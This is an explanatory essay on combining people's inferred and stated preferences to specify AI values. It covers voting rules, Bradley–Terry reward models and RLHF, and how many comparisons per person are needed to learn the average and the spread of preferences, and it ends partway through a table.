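# Aggregating inferred rather than stated preferences when specifying AI values

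## What it means to vote with estimated preferences

Developers who want an AI system to reflect many people's values have to combine preferences that conflict. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, provides voting rules and theorems about what those rules achieve. The theorems assume that people's votes are known. But an AI system makes far more decisions than anybody could vote on, so developers usually collect a few choices from each person, fit a statistical model that predicts the rest, and combine the predictions. The theorems alone don't establish whether they still hold when predictions replace votes.

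*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a small system of this kind, built with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Employees choose who receives each donation, and each employee may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation favours wealthier areas, where many donors are, but sending it where need is greatest means longer drives for volunteers. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff all have a stake in that trade-off, but they could not meet to vote on every donation.

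So the researchers asked for choices in advance. A web application generated two hypothetical recipients and described each by features such as travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the weeks since its last donation. The participant picked the one that should get the food. Participants answered 40 to 50 such questions in a first session, and 13 of them later answered 50 to 100 more. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues) puts the total at roughly 100 per person. The researchers then fitted a model to each participant's answers. When a donation comes in, each model ranks the hundreds of possible recipients. A voting rule (Borda count, explained below) merges the rankings, and an employee sees the resulting list.

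The procedure has four steps: researchers collect people's choices, fit a model to each person, combine the models' predictions, and act on the result. People's own judgements enter during the first two steps. When a donation arrives, every vote counted is an estimate of how a person would vote. Kahng and colleagues call this virtual democracy, a vote among learned models of individual people instead of the people themselves.

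The idea comes from *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), which considered machines that face moral dilemmas, such as a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash or a program that decides which patient receives a kidney. People disagree about such cases, but a system's designers could infer what many people value and combine the results without settling who is right. One way to combine them is to build a model of each person's moral views and have the models vote on the options. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which also credits an earlier position paper by Greene and colleagues, turned this suggestion into a working system for the car dilemma. A car in an emergency has no time to run a million models, so the system merges them into one beforehand.

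Conitzer and colleagues also hoped that the aggregate might be morally better than any single person, because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out among many people. That works for mistakes people make independently. Fitting a model to each person adds further mistakes, and the same one may appear in everybody's model. In the food project, Lee and colleagues left the type of organisation (shelter, pantry and so on) out of the features because they feared it would prompt biased answers. The choice is defensible, but if most stakeholders do care about the type, every model omits that preference, and adding more voters does not correct the error.

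Researchers have since used language models to try to predict a wider range of preferences. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero trained "digital twins" of Brazilian volunteers to predict their preferences on policy proposals they had not judged. The volunteers had chosen between random pairs drawn from 67 proposals. The thesis traces augmented democracy, the idea of using software agents to let citizens take part in more decisions, to a 2018 proposal by Hidalgo. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses predicted ballots only for voters who miss a round and counts them together with the real votes.

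Developers have begun applying related methods to the behaviour of AI systems. OpenAI had participants rank four possible responses to a prompt and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected written scoring criteria from a crowd and found that scores based on those criteria predicted human rankings outside the sample.

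### Stated and inferred preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked about the options being decided on. An inferred preference is a model's estimate, based on a person's other choices or behaviour, of what they would prefer among options they weren't asked about.

For aggregation, it is more useful to distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones than from revealed ones, as economists usually do. A person's reports and choices both count as stated preferences if they concern the options under decision. A preference is inferred when reports or choices about some options are used to estimate it for others. In the economists' standard distinction, given in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences are what people report about themselves and revealed preferences are what their choices in real settings show, and the two often diverge. *Should I State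 or Should I Show?* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, since a person can either write instructions for an agent or give it a record of past choices.

A volunteer who picks an invented shelter over an invented pantry in a pairwise comparison has stated a preference between those two. A model infers a preference when it extends that answer to a real pantry with a different travel time and poverty rate. The data rarely determine how to extend it. If the option the volunteer chose was both closer and poorer than the alternative, the choice doesn't show how many extra minutes the volunteer would drive to reach a place with a poverty rate one point higher.

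*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which feedback on a language model has to be generalised: from the responses people compared to other responses, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. The food charity also had to generalise from its participants to a wider population. The families who eat the food took no part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

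Stated choices are not perfectly reliable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a search for annotators who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In 44 cases, the same person had given the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, ratings at least 15 points apart, and sometimes 90. Because the search targeted contradictions, these cases don't show how common they are. They do show that a person's answer can differ from their underlying preference even before a model is used to estimate that preference.

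### Three kinds of data

How much a model can infer depends on how many choices it has from each person and whether anyone recorded who made them.

In the food project, each person is known and has answered about 100 questions, enough to fit a separate model for each person without using anyone else's answers. Larger datasets of this kind exist for language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one called Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 comparisons each.

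Other datasets have many people but only a few choices from each. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website that presents dilemmas for self-driving cars. The average visitor answered 14 dilemmas, which varied in the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species. Fourteen answers are too few to determine most of a person's trade-offs, so an individual estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

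The case with the least data per person is the usual one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method described below. *PRISM-X* (2026) names three well-known collections, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and WildChat, that lack stable user identifiers or rich information about users. *PEARL* (2026) puts Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, at about 200,000 anonymous users. Someone may well have voted fifty times, but no record links those votes, so they look the same as votes from fifty people. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as extracting only about one bit per voter. That is too little to model an individual, so the data can support at most an estimate of the population's preferences.

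### Profiles and voting rules

A preference profile is the list of every person's ranking of the options, and it is the input to a voting rule. Suppose five stakeholders rank a pantry, a shelter and an after-school programme:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | pantry | shelter | programme |
| 2 | shelter | programme | pantry |

A majority comparison shows which of two options more than half the voters prefer. Here the pantry beats both the shelter and the programme by 3 to 2, and the shelter beats the programme by 5 to 0. The three results are consistent, ranking the pantry first, the shelter second and the programme third.

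A group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks pantry, shelter, programme, another ranks shelter, programme, pantry, and a third ranks programme, pantry, shelter, then the pantry beats the shelter, the shelter beats the programme, and the programme beats the pantry, each by 2 to 1. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle.

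A pairwise-majority consistent rule returns the ranking given by the head-to-head majorities whenever these contain no cycle. The Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze rules are all of this kind. All three rank the pantry first on the five-person profile, and they can differ only where there are cycles or ties.

Borda count instead gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. The shelter gets one point from each of the three people who put it second and two from each of the two who put it first, for a total of 7. The pantry gets 6 and the programme 2. So Borda count picks the shelter, which nobody ranks last, over the pantry, which a majority prefers. Both answers are reasonable, and the choice between the rules matters even when every ballot is accurate.

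Anonymous comparisons yield only a tally for each pair of options, not a profile of individual rankings. Suppose one person ranks pantry, shelter, programme and another ranks them in reverse. They split 1 to 1 on every pair, and so do two people who rank shelter, pantry, programme and its reverse. The tallies are identical, although the pantry is somebody's favourite only in the first group. Borda count and the three majority rules just named can be computed from the tallies alone, but a rule that counts first places cannot.

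### Utilities, reward models and RLHF

To predict how a person would rank options they have never seen, a model needs some account of why they made their past choices. The most common is the linear utility model, which assumes that a person's utility for an option (a number for how much they value the option) is a weighted sum of the option's features, with weights that differ between people. This is written u(x) = θ · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of option x and θ lists the person's weights. For language models, φ(x) is an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent a text.

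Suppose there are only two features, minutes of travel and percentage of people in poverty. The pantry is 10 minutes away in an area with 15% poverty, and the shelter is 30 minutes away in an area with 45%. A volunteer with weights of −0.10 per minute and 0.02 per percentage point values the pantry at −0.7 and the shelter at −2.1. A pantry worker with weights of −0.02 and 0.10 values them at 1.3 and 3.9. If an after-school programme is added, 20 minutes away in an area with 33% poverty, its estimated value using the same weights is −1.34 for the volunteer and 2.9 for the worker. That places it in the middle of both rankings, though neither person has stated a view on it.

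People do not choose with perfect regularity, so the model also needs a rule for how utilities produce choices. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The choice sharpness β measures how reliably choices follow utility. Papers also call it temperature or inverse temperature, and some write it as η. With β = 1, the volunteer, whose utilities for the pantry and the shelter differ by 1.4, picks the pantry about 80% of the time. With β = 3, the volunteer picks it more than 98% of the time, and with β = 0, both options are equally likely. The food project used the similar Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with one from the normal distribution.

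Choices depend on β and the utility gap only through their product, so a person with strong preferences and erratic answers can look exactly like a person with mild preferences and steady answers. This matters for any method that adds up utilities across people.

In RLHF, people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses, to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version.

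Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 70 prefer A. With β = 1 and nothing else constraining the scores, the best fit puts A ahead of B by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. One hesitant annotator who chose A 70 times out of 100 would produce the same gap, so the fitted scores don't distinguish a divided population from an undecided individual. Fitting one score for everybody also acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended it to.

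### What a guarantee covers

A social choice guarantee is a proved statement about what a voting rule will do on every profile of a certain kind. Unanimity means that if everyone prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y. Strategyproofness means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A welfare bound limits how far the average utility of the chosen outcome can fall below the best achievable. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the field is equally well known for its impossibility results. These results, such as Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, show that no rule can have every desirable property at once, so choosing a rule means choosing which guarantees to keep.

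The proofs concern true preferences, or ballots that report them. In the example with five stakeholders, the model of one of the three pantry supporters might wrongly rank the shelter above the pantry. The shelter would then beat the pantry 3 to 2 in the predicted profile, and any pairwise-majority consistent rule would have to put the shelter first, even though a majority of the stakeholders actually prefer the pantry.

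A single prediction error can also hide a unanimous preference. All five people prefer the shelter to the programme, but if one person's model gets that pair wrong, the predicted vote is 4 to 1. The guarantee that a rule will follow a unanimous preference then no longer applies, though most rules would still rank the shelter higher. Fitting one shared reward model can override a unanimous preference even when the data contain no errors. Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear reward model fitted to every annotator's complete set of comparisons can score one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

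Strategyproofness has a further difficulty in a virtual democracy, because stakeholders submit no ballots, only the answers that train their models, and a proof about ballots does not cover those answers. Welfare bounds allow for some missing information, since comparisons show which option a person prefers but not by how much. However, they still assume a known relation between the comparisons and the underlying utilities.

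Kahng and colleagues define a property that a voting rule has if it is likely to produce the same output from noisy estimates of preferences as from the true preferences. Their models predicted about nine in ten comparisons correctly, so a ranking of several hundred recipients would still contain many wrongly ordered pairs.

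## Deciding what to ask and how many choices to collect per person

Before fitting a model to people's choices, developers have to decide which choices to ask for and how many to collect from each person. The number affects what they can learn as well as how accurately they can learn it. With one comparison per person, developers can, under some assumptions, find the option with the highest average utility, but they cannot learn how unequally people would fare under it, however many people they ask. Collecting two answers per person removes that limit, as long as developers record which answers came from the same person.

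### What one comparison per person reveals

Ge and colleagues use the linear utility model, u(x) = θ · φ(x), and call a person's list of weights θ their type. With d features, types lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions, so people can differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. A comparison depends only on the difference q between the two options' features, and a voter picks the first option when θ · q is positive. The developer can choose any q, which means that for any direction in feature space, somebody can produce two options that differ in exactly that direction.

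Suppose one voter answered a comparison in every direction. Score each answer 1 if the voter picks the first option and 0 otherwise, multiply each query q by its score, and average the results. Only the queries that scored 1 remain, and they fill the half of the sphere centred on θ. For each of them that leans to one side of θ, another leans equally far to the other side. The sideways parts cancel, and the average points exactly along θ:

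average of (answer × q) = c · θ

The constant c depends only on d, the number of features. It is 1/π, or about 0.32, for two features and close to 1/√(2πd) for many. Nobody has to answer every query, because the order of averaging doesn't matter. If each of many voters answers one random query, the average of answer times query approaches c times the average type. Dividing by c gives the average type, and multiplying that by an option's features gives the option's average utility.

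Suppose 60% of voters care only about how near a recipient is, with type (1, 0), and 40% care only about need, with type (0, 1). Multiplying each answer by its query and averaging the results gives about (0.19, 0.13), and dividing by 1/π gives (0.6, 0.4). A pantry with features (0.6, 0.1) then has an average utility of 0.40, and a shelter with features (0.4, 0.9) has 0.60. The pantry would win a direct vote 60 to 40. The random queries still identify the shelter as the option with higher average utility, because they measure people's trade-offs in every direction, and the fixed length of the types turns those trade-offs into intensities.

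The argument depends heavily on that last step. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that if each type can have any utilities, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even which option has the higher average utility. The free choice of queries matters too, since with a fixed set of comparisons the worst-case loss of welfare can be large. Free choice is a reasonable assumption for the food charity, whose web application invented recipients and could give them any travel time and poverty rate. But for a language model, somebody would have to write two responses whose embeddings differ in a prescribed direction. If most pairs differ in length, the sideways parts no longer cancel and the estimate tilts towards length. Ge and colleagues leave restricted sets of queries as an open problem.

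The number of voters needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the error in the average type. With 1,000 features, it takes about 310,000 voters to reduce the typical error to 0.1, more than the roughly 200,000 users of Chatbot Arena. An error of 0.1 is small if people mostly agree and the average type has a length near 1, but if they disagree so much that its length is 0.2, the error is half that length.

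If voters answer noisily, following the Bradley–Terry model, the average still points along θ, but c shrinks. With 100 features, queries of length 1 and β = 1, c falls from about 0.04 to 0.0025, so the same precision takes roughly 250 times as many voters. If some people answer more consistently than others, the estimate gives them more weight.

### Why it cannot reveal the spread

Suppose people judge chatbot responses by length and formality. In one population, half want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal responses, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In both populations, everyone who picks the first option in a comparison has an opposite who picks the second, so every comparison splits 50–50 and the average type is zero.

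A long response in a neutral tone, with features (1, 0), has an average utility of 0 in either population. In the population divided over length, half of the people get 1 and half get −1, while in the population divided over formality, everybody gets 0. An objective that subtracts the standard deviation from the average therefore scores the response −1 in the first population and 0 in the second, but the developer cannot tell from single comparisons which population is answering. Single comparisons cannot distinguish between any populations in which each type is exactly as common as its opposite. They do determine how much more common each type is than its opposite, which is more information than the average alone, but not how common the two are together.

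Every type in this model has length 1, so nobody is indifferent to everything. Real annotators can be, but their indifference can't be seen in forced choices. Suppose response B is worth 0 to everyone. In an indifferent population, response A is also worth 0 to everyone, and people who must pick one choose at random. In a divided population, A is worth 1 to half the people and −1 to the other half. Both populations pick A half the time, and the average utility of A is 0 in both. A rule that protects the worst-off person can accept A in the indifferent population but must reject it in the divided one, where half the people would be worse off with A than with B.

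*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much forced choices hide. It adds another population that would give the same data, in which everyone has a preference at each moment but it fluctuates at random. The ambiguity also arises when answers split unevenly. If 70% of anonymous answers favour A, there may be nobody who is indifferent, or 60% could be indifferent and answer by coin toss while the other 40% all want A.

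Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. In the divided population, two strangers disagree half the time, but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer. In the indifferent population, people contradict themselves as often as strangers disagree. The difference between the rate at which strangers disagree and the rate at which people contradict themselves therefore measures lasting disagreement. Allowing "no preference" as an answer also separates indifference from preferences that fluctuate.

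Saravanan and colleagues treat each question separately, so the data needed adds up quickly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether lasting disagreement and indifference on one question exceed chosen thresholds, and the true values lie 0.1 away from those thresholds. Under their bounds, about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with "no preference" allowed are sufficient for 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough. In simulations with 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each richer kind per question, the method was reliable only when it used both repeated pairs and a "no preference" option. The linear model needs much less data because it pools answers across questions, but this works only if its features capture what people care about.

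Repeating a question also relies on the person's preference staying the same between the two answers, and on the person not simply remembering their first answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how much annotators' ratings varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators for a developer to remove.

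### Two linked comparisons

A second answer helps even if it is to a different question. Return to the populations divided over length and over formality, and ask each person two questions:

1. Do you prefer a long formal response to a short informal one?
2. Do you prefer a long informal response to a short formal one?

In a population divided over length, people who want length say yes to both questions and people who want brevity say no to both. In a population divided over formality, people who want formality say yes and then no, and people who want informality say no and then yes. Each question splits 50–50 in both populations, so the developer can tell the populations apart only by checking whether each person's two answers match, which requires recording who gave each answer.

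The general method extends the averaging argument to random pairs of queries. For each voter, it assigns a pair the product of its two queries if both score 1, and zero otherwise, then averages over all the pairs. This average is c² times the product of the voter's type with itself. Dividing by c² and averaging over voters gives the population's second moment, a table of the average product of every two weights. The second moment and the average type together determine the spread of utilities for any option.

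Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter identify the entire distribution of types, not only its spread. One comparison per voter already determines the average of every odd power of a weight, such as θ₁ or θ₁³, but not of even powers such as θ₁². An even power is the product of two odd powers, so each of a person's two answers can provide a very noisy estimate of one factor. Averaging the products of these estimates over many people gives the correct average for the even power. Both answers must come from the same person, because answers from different people would yield only the product of the two factors' averages. Only one distribution on the sphere fits the full set of such averages (the moments).

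Even when a distribution of preferences can be identified in principle, estimating it may take too many voters to be practical. With d features and k comparisons per voter, the number of voters that suffices to estimate the kth moment grows like d to the power k/2, with the exponent rounded up. With only two comparisons per voter, the proved bound grows like (d + 1) to the power 3k + 2. For the fourth moment with ten features, these factors are 100 with four comparisons per voter and about 380 trillion with two. A better method might narrow the gap, but for anyone who needs more than the spread, it is safer to plan on more than two comparisons per voter.

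Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons without assuming linear utilities. They train a model on pairs of answers from the same person to predict the chance that someone would give both, then use it to predict how often a person would give the same answer twice. From this they estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies across people, and they prove that the usual estimators cannot do this from anonymous data. The estimate lets them approximately correct a language model's training, but it does not give them the exact average.

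Shirali and colleagues also consider the other extreme, in which each pair is labelled by someone of every type. Their method then learns only from pairs on which all types agree. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. For this test, they redrew the simulated labels until all types agreed. They prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly and converges on the right answer must discard the disagreements. Fitting a reward model for each type makes use of the disagreements but requires training and storing several models.

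### One graded answer

Instead of asking a person twice, a developer can ask whether they strongly prefer the first option. Ge and colleagues model this as a threshold: the voter says yes only if θ · q exceeds some τ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose τ = 0.8 and the first option is longer than the second but no more formal. Half of a population divided over length would report a strong preference for it, but nobody in a population divided over formality would. An ordinary comparison sorts voters into two opposite halves of the sphere, and this symmetry hides how their preferences are spread. The graded question breaks the symmetry by picking out a smaller cap.

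One graded answer per person identifies the average and spread of the distribution for every τ, and the whole distribution for almost every τ. The exceptions matter in practice because the calculation divides by a number close to zero when τ is near one of them. For that reason, Ge and colleagues do not estimate how many voters the method needs, and the only results they extend to noisy answers are those for ordinary comparisons.

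Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an option takes them little extra effort, but it needs a stronger assumption than linked comparisons do. "Strong" has to mean the same utility gap to everyone. Otherwise, people who use the word freely will seem to have more intense preferences than they do. The developer must also control how far apart the two options are, as well as the direction in which they differ. Strength labels already exist for language models. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset used them to shift or weight a reward model's training loss. This makes better use of each comparison when fitting one shared score, but it doesn't estimate how preferences vary across people.

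### One choice among three

A person can also reveal more by choosing the best of three responses than by choosing between two. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with lengths −1, 0 and 1, and people choose by the three-option version of Bradley–Terry. Half the population has a weight of 3 on length and half has −3. When offered any two of the responses, this population splits 50–50, just as a population that doesn't care about length would. When offered all three, it picks the medium response less than 5% of the time, compared with a third of the time for the population that doesn't care about length.

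*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights in a linear model. For this result to hold, the options must vary enough in every feature, the options people see must not depend on their preferences, and the distribution must not have extremely heavy tails. The noise must also follow the assumed formula, because the inference relies on how often people pick the middle option by mistake.

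The experiment simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice per user. When users chose between two phrases, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of preferences correctly. With three phrases, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on ample data with the true personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposites. Adding a third option helps where the theory predicts, but one choice per person is still very little data.

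In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result without features. They assume that people's utilities for n options follow a joint normal distribution, and estimate which options the same people tend to like. Choices among three options can reveal these correlations, which pairwise choices cannot. The number of choices needed for an estimation error of ε grows with n²/ε², and no method can improve on this rate. The number guaranteed to suffice also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options. Because three options have six orderings, γ is at most 1/6 and the factor exceeds 10¹⁸, so only experiments can show whether samples of realistic size suffice.

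Models were tested on predicting a person's choice from their ranking of four other options. On synthetic data where the options were equally popular on average but preferences for them were strongly correlated, a model fitted to pairs was 50% accurate and one fitted to triples was 79% accurate. On real ratings of films and jokes, the model fitted to triples barely improved on a standard model without correlations, because some items were more popular than others. The correlations mattered more for choosing a set. For a sushi menu of two items, the standard model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The model fitted to triples replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people then found one of their favourites on the menu.

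Annotators have to read a third response, which may be long. Some developers already require this extra reading but lose its benefit because, as Halpern and colleagues note, pipelines often convert rankings of several responses into separate pairwise labels.

### Identifiers and response times

When annotators already answer many questions, linking each person's answers with a code adds no work for them. But it requires their preferences to stay stable during the session, and it raises a privacy concern, because dozens of linked opinions may identify someone even without a name.

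Linking each person's answers also changes how best to divide a fixed number of answers among people. With 10,000 answers, asking 10,000 people once gives the best estimate of the average but no information about the spread. Asking 5,000 people twice gives 5,000 linked pairs. Asking 1,000 people ten times gives 45,000 pairs, but they overlap and come from fewer people, so they are less informative than 45,000 independent pairs.

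Virtual democracy needs even more choices per person because it requires each individual's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering these weights takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. That minimum is enough only if the developer knows the probability of each choice, which can't be learned from a single answer. About 100 answers may be enough for a few features describing a food pantry, but not for an embedding with thousands of dimensions.

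Response times could in principle replace strength labels, if people decide faster when they care more. They are easy to record, but they also depend on the length of the text and how carefully someone reads. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other re-read responses more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Both habits take time, so a slow answer could reflect care or indecision.

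### Matching the data to the objective

An objective that goes beyond average utility also needs a zero point for each person's utility. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities changes none of their choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of people's utilities give a ranking that doesn't depend on such shifts. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an option whose features are all zero is worth 0 to everyone, which can't be tested with any number of comparisons.

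Under this assumption, the number of voters needed depends heavily on the objective. For average welfare, halving the error takes four times as many voters. For average welfare minus a multiple of the standard deviation, the proved bound requires sixteen times as many. Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, is defined only if everyone's utility is positive, which rules out populations in which two people have exactly opposite utilities. If utilities lie between 1 and 9, four moments approximate Nash welfare to within 0.025.

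A representative committee is a set of options chosen so that each person likes at least one of them. Ge and colleagues' bound for this objective requires about 2Bd/ε moments, where B is the largest possible utility, d is the number of features and ε is the error. With ten features, B = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 200 moments. Assuming a shape for the distribution, such as the normal one in the sushi experiment, is more practical.

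| Objective | What the developer must learn | Minimum data per person | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Average type | One comparison, anonymous | Freely chosen queries and a common utility scale |
| Inequality-averse welfare (average minus a multiple of the standard deviation) | Average and spread | Two linked comparisons, one strong/weak answer, or one choice among three | Many more voters for the same precision |
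| Nash welfare | Several moments | The same in principle; about four linked comparisons in the example above | Everyone's utility must be positive and within a known range |
| Representative committee | Nearly the whole distribution | The same in principle | Hundreds of moments, or an assumed shape for the distribution |

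## Estimating each person's preferences and their errors

The food project reached roughly 90% accuracy using about 100 answers from each stakeholder. PRISM has far fewer answers per user, and the best personal models of 2026 beat a single shared model on it by less than two percentage points. Later guarantees also depend on whether the errors are random or lean the same way in many people's models, which accuracy does not measure.

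### Fitting one person's model

Fitting starts from a list of features for each option. The food project used seven. Noothigattu and colleagues used 23 for Moral Machine: whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 types of victim (such as female doctors or dogs), and the total number of victims.

The linear utility model gives each person one unknown weight per feature. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the person's recorded answers as probable as possible. If the person chose option xⱼ over option zⱼ in question j, the fit maximises

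sum over all j of log F(θ · (φ(xⱼ) − φ(zⱼ)))

where F converts a gap in utility into a probability. F is the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and the normal curve in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which both projects used. The sum has no false peaks, so a computer that keeps moving uphill will reach the best weights.

Suppose a volunteer answers 20 questions. In ten of them, one recipient is 10 minutes closer than the other and the poverty rates are equal. The volunteer picks the closer recipient eight times. In the other ten, one recipient is 10 minutes farther away but its area has a poverty rate 30 points higher. The volunteer picks the farther recipient four times. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights reproduce both shares exactly. In the first set, the closer recipient's score must be higher by ln(8/2), or 1.39, so each extra minute lowers a score by 0.139. In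 the second set, the farther recipient's score minus the closer one's must be ln(4/6), or −0.41. The extra 10 minutes lower the farther recipient's score by 1.39, so the 30 points of poverty must raise it by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, or about 0.033 per point.

The model can now rank recipients the volunteer has never seen. The last column shows what the utilities would have been if the volunteer had picked the poorer recipient three times instead of four.

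| Recipient | Minutes | Poverty rate | Utility | Utility after one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth centre | 18 | 50% | −0.86 | −1.60 |
| Church pantry | 12 | 20% | −1.01 | −1.30 |
| Night shelter | 25 | 60% | −1.50 | −2.39 |

The youth centre ranks first, but the model gives only a 54% chance that the volunteer would choose it over the church pantry, and one different answer out of 20 would put the pantry first. Rankings don't include this uncertainty, so a voting rule that takes rankings as its input can't account for it.

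Maximum likelihood breaks down when answers are scarce. If the volunteer had picked the closer recipient all ten times, the formula would give ln(10/0), and no finite weight would be large enough. A similar problem arises for almost anyone who answers fewer questions than there are features, because some set of weights will usually reproduce any answers they give. A typical Moral Machine visitor gives 14 answers, so a model with 23 weights can fit them all and still predict the next one badly.

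Noothigattu and colleagues could not check their individual models against real group decisions, so they simulated 20 voters with ten features each. The Borda winner among five options under the fitted models matched the winner under the true models 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Individual predictions may be less accurate, because errors can cancel among 20 voters and the simulated voters' preferences followed the same linear model that the researchers fitted.

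Developers can try to ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on a person's earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how much this helps depends on whether the modelling assumptions hold and how much the person's answers vary.

### Borrowing from other people

When one person gives too few answers, the estimate of their preferences has to draw on other people's answers too. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by assuming that each person's weights come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual weights together. Kim and colleagues (2018) built one for Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, and according to Noothigattu and colleagues it predicted comparisons more accurately.

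Pulling each person's estimate toward the population average biases it most for people far from that average. Suppose the weight people give to some consideration averages 1 across the population, with a standard deviation of 1, and a single answer measures it with an error variance of 10. After n answers, the estimate puts a share n/(n + 10) on the person's own data and the rest on the population average. For someone whose true weight is −1, the estimate then averages 0.33 after five answers, −0.17 after 14 and −0.82 after 100. After five answers, the estimate typically has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that this person sides with the majority.

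Borrowing still improves the estimates on average, cutting the expected squared error across the population from 2 to 0.67 after five answers. For the person at −1, the expected squared error is 2 with or without borrowing, but borrowing makes the errors lean towards the majority instead of falling evenly on both sides of −1. The errors for everyone else who dissents also lean towards the majority.

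Models for chatbots usually borrow in another way. They learn a few scoring functions that everybody shares and give each user a personal weight on each function:

reward for user i = wᵢ₁ · φ₁ + wᵢ₂ · φ₂ + … + wᵢₖ · φₖ

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two shared functions were enough. Its method also learns a common set of starting weights, so that one small adjustment to fit a new user's answers improves predictions as much as possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the uncertainty about each user's preferences. Its model turns every comparison into an estimate with its own margin of error and gives more weight to the precise ones. A user with three consistent answers therefore gets a wider margin of error than one with nineteen.

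In Lee and Kweon's model, a user's weights on the shared functions cannot be negative and must add up to one. So if every function scores one response above another, the model predicts that every possible user prefers the higher-scoring response. It can correctly predict the preference of someone with the opposite taste only if the training data included enough similar people for one of the functions to capture that taste.

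Other methods fit one model per group instead of one per person. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) judged about 13 answers per Moral Machine respondent too few for accurate personal models, so they fitted one model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and used each model as a voter. Kim and colleagues had already found that grouping respondents by country improved predictions. But a person who disagrees with most of their compatriots has no voter of their own in this system, and a country split evenly on a question looks the same as one whose residents hardly care about it. Each country also gets one vote, regardless of how many responses it supplied.

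### Accuracy with few answers per person

A coin toss predicts 50% of comparisons correctly. The table gives overall accuracy for known and new users together.

| Work | Data | One shared model | Best personalised model |
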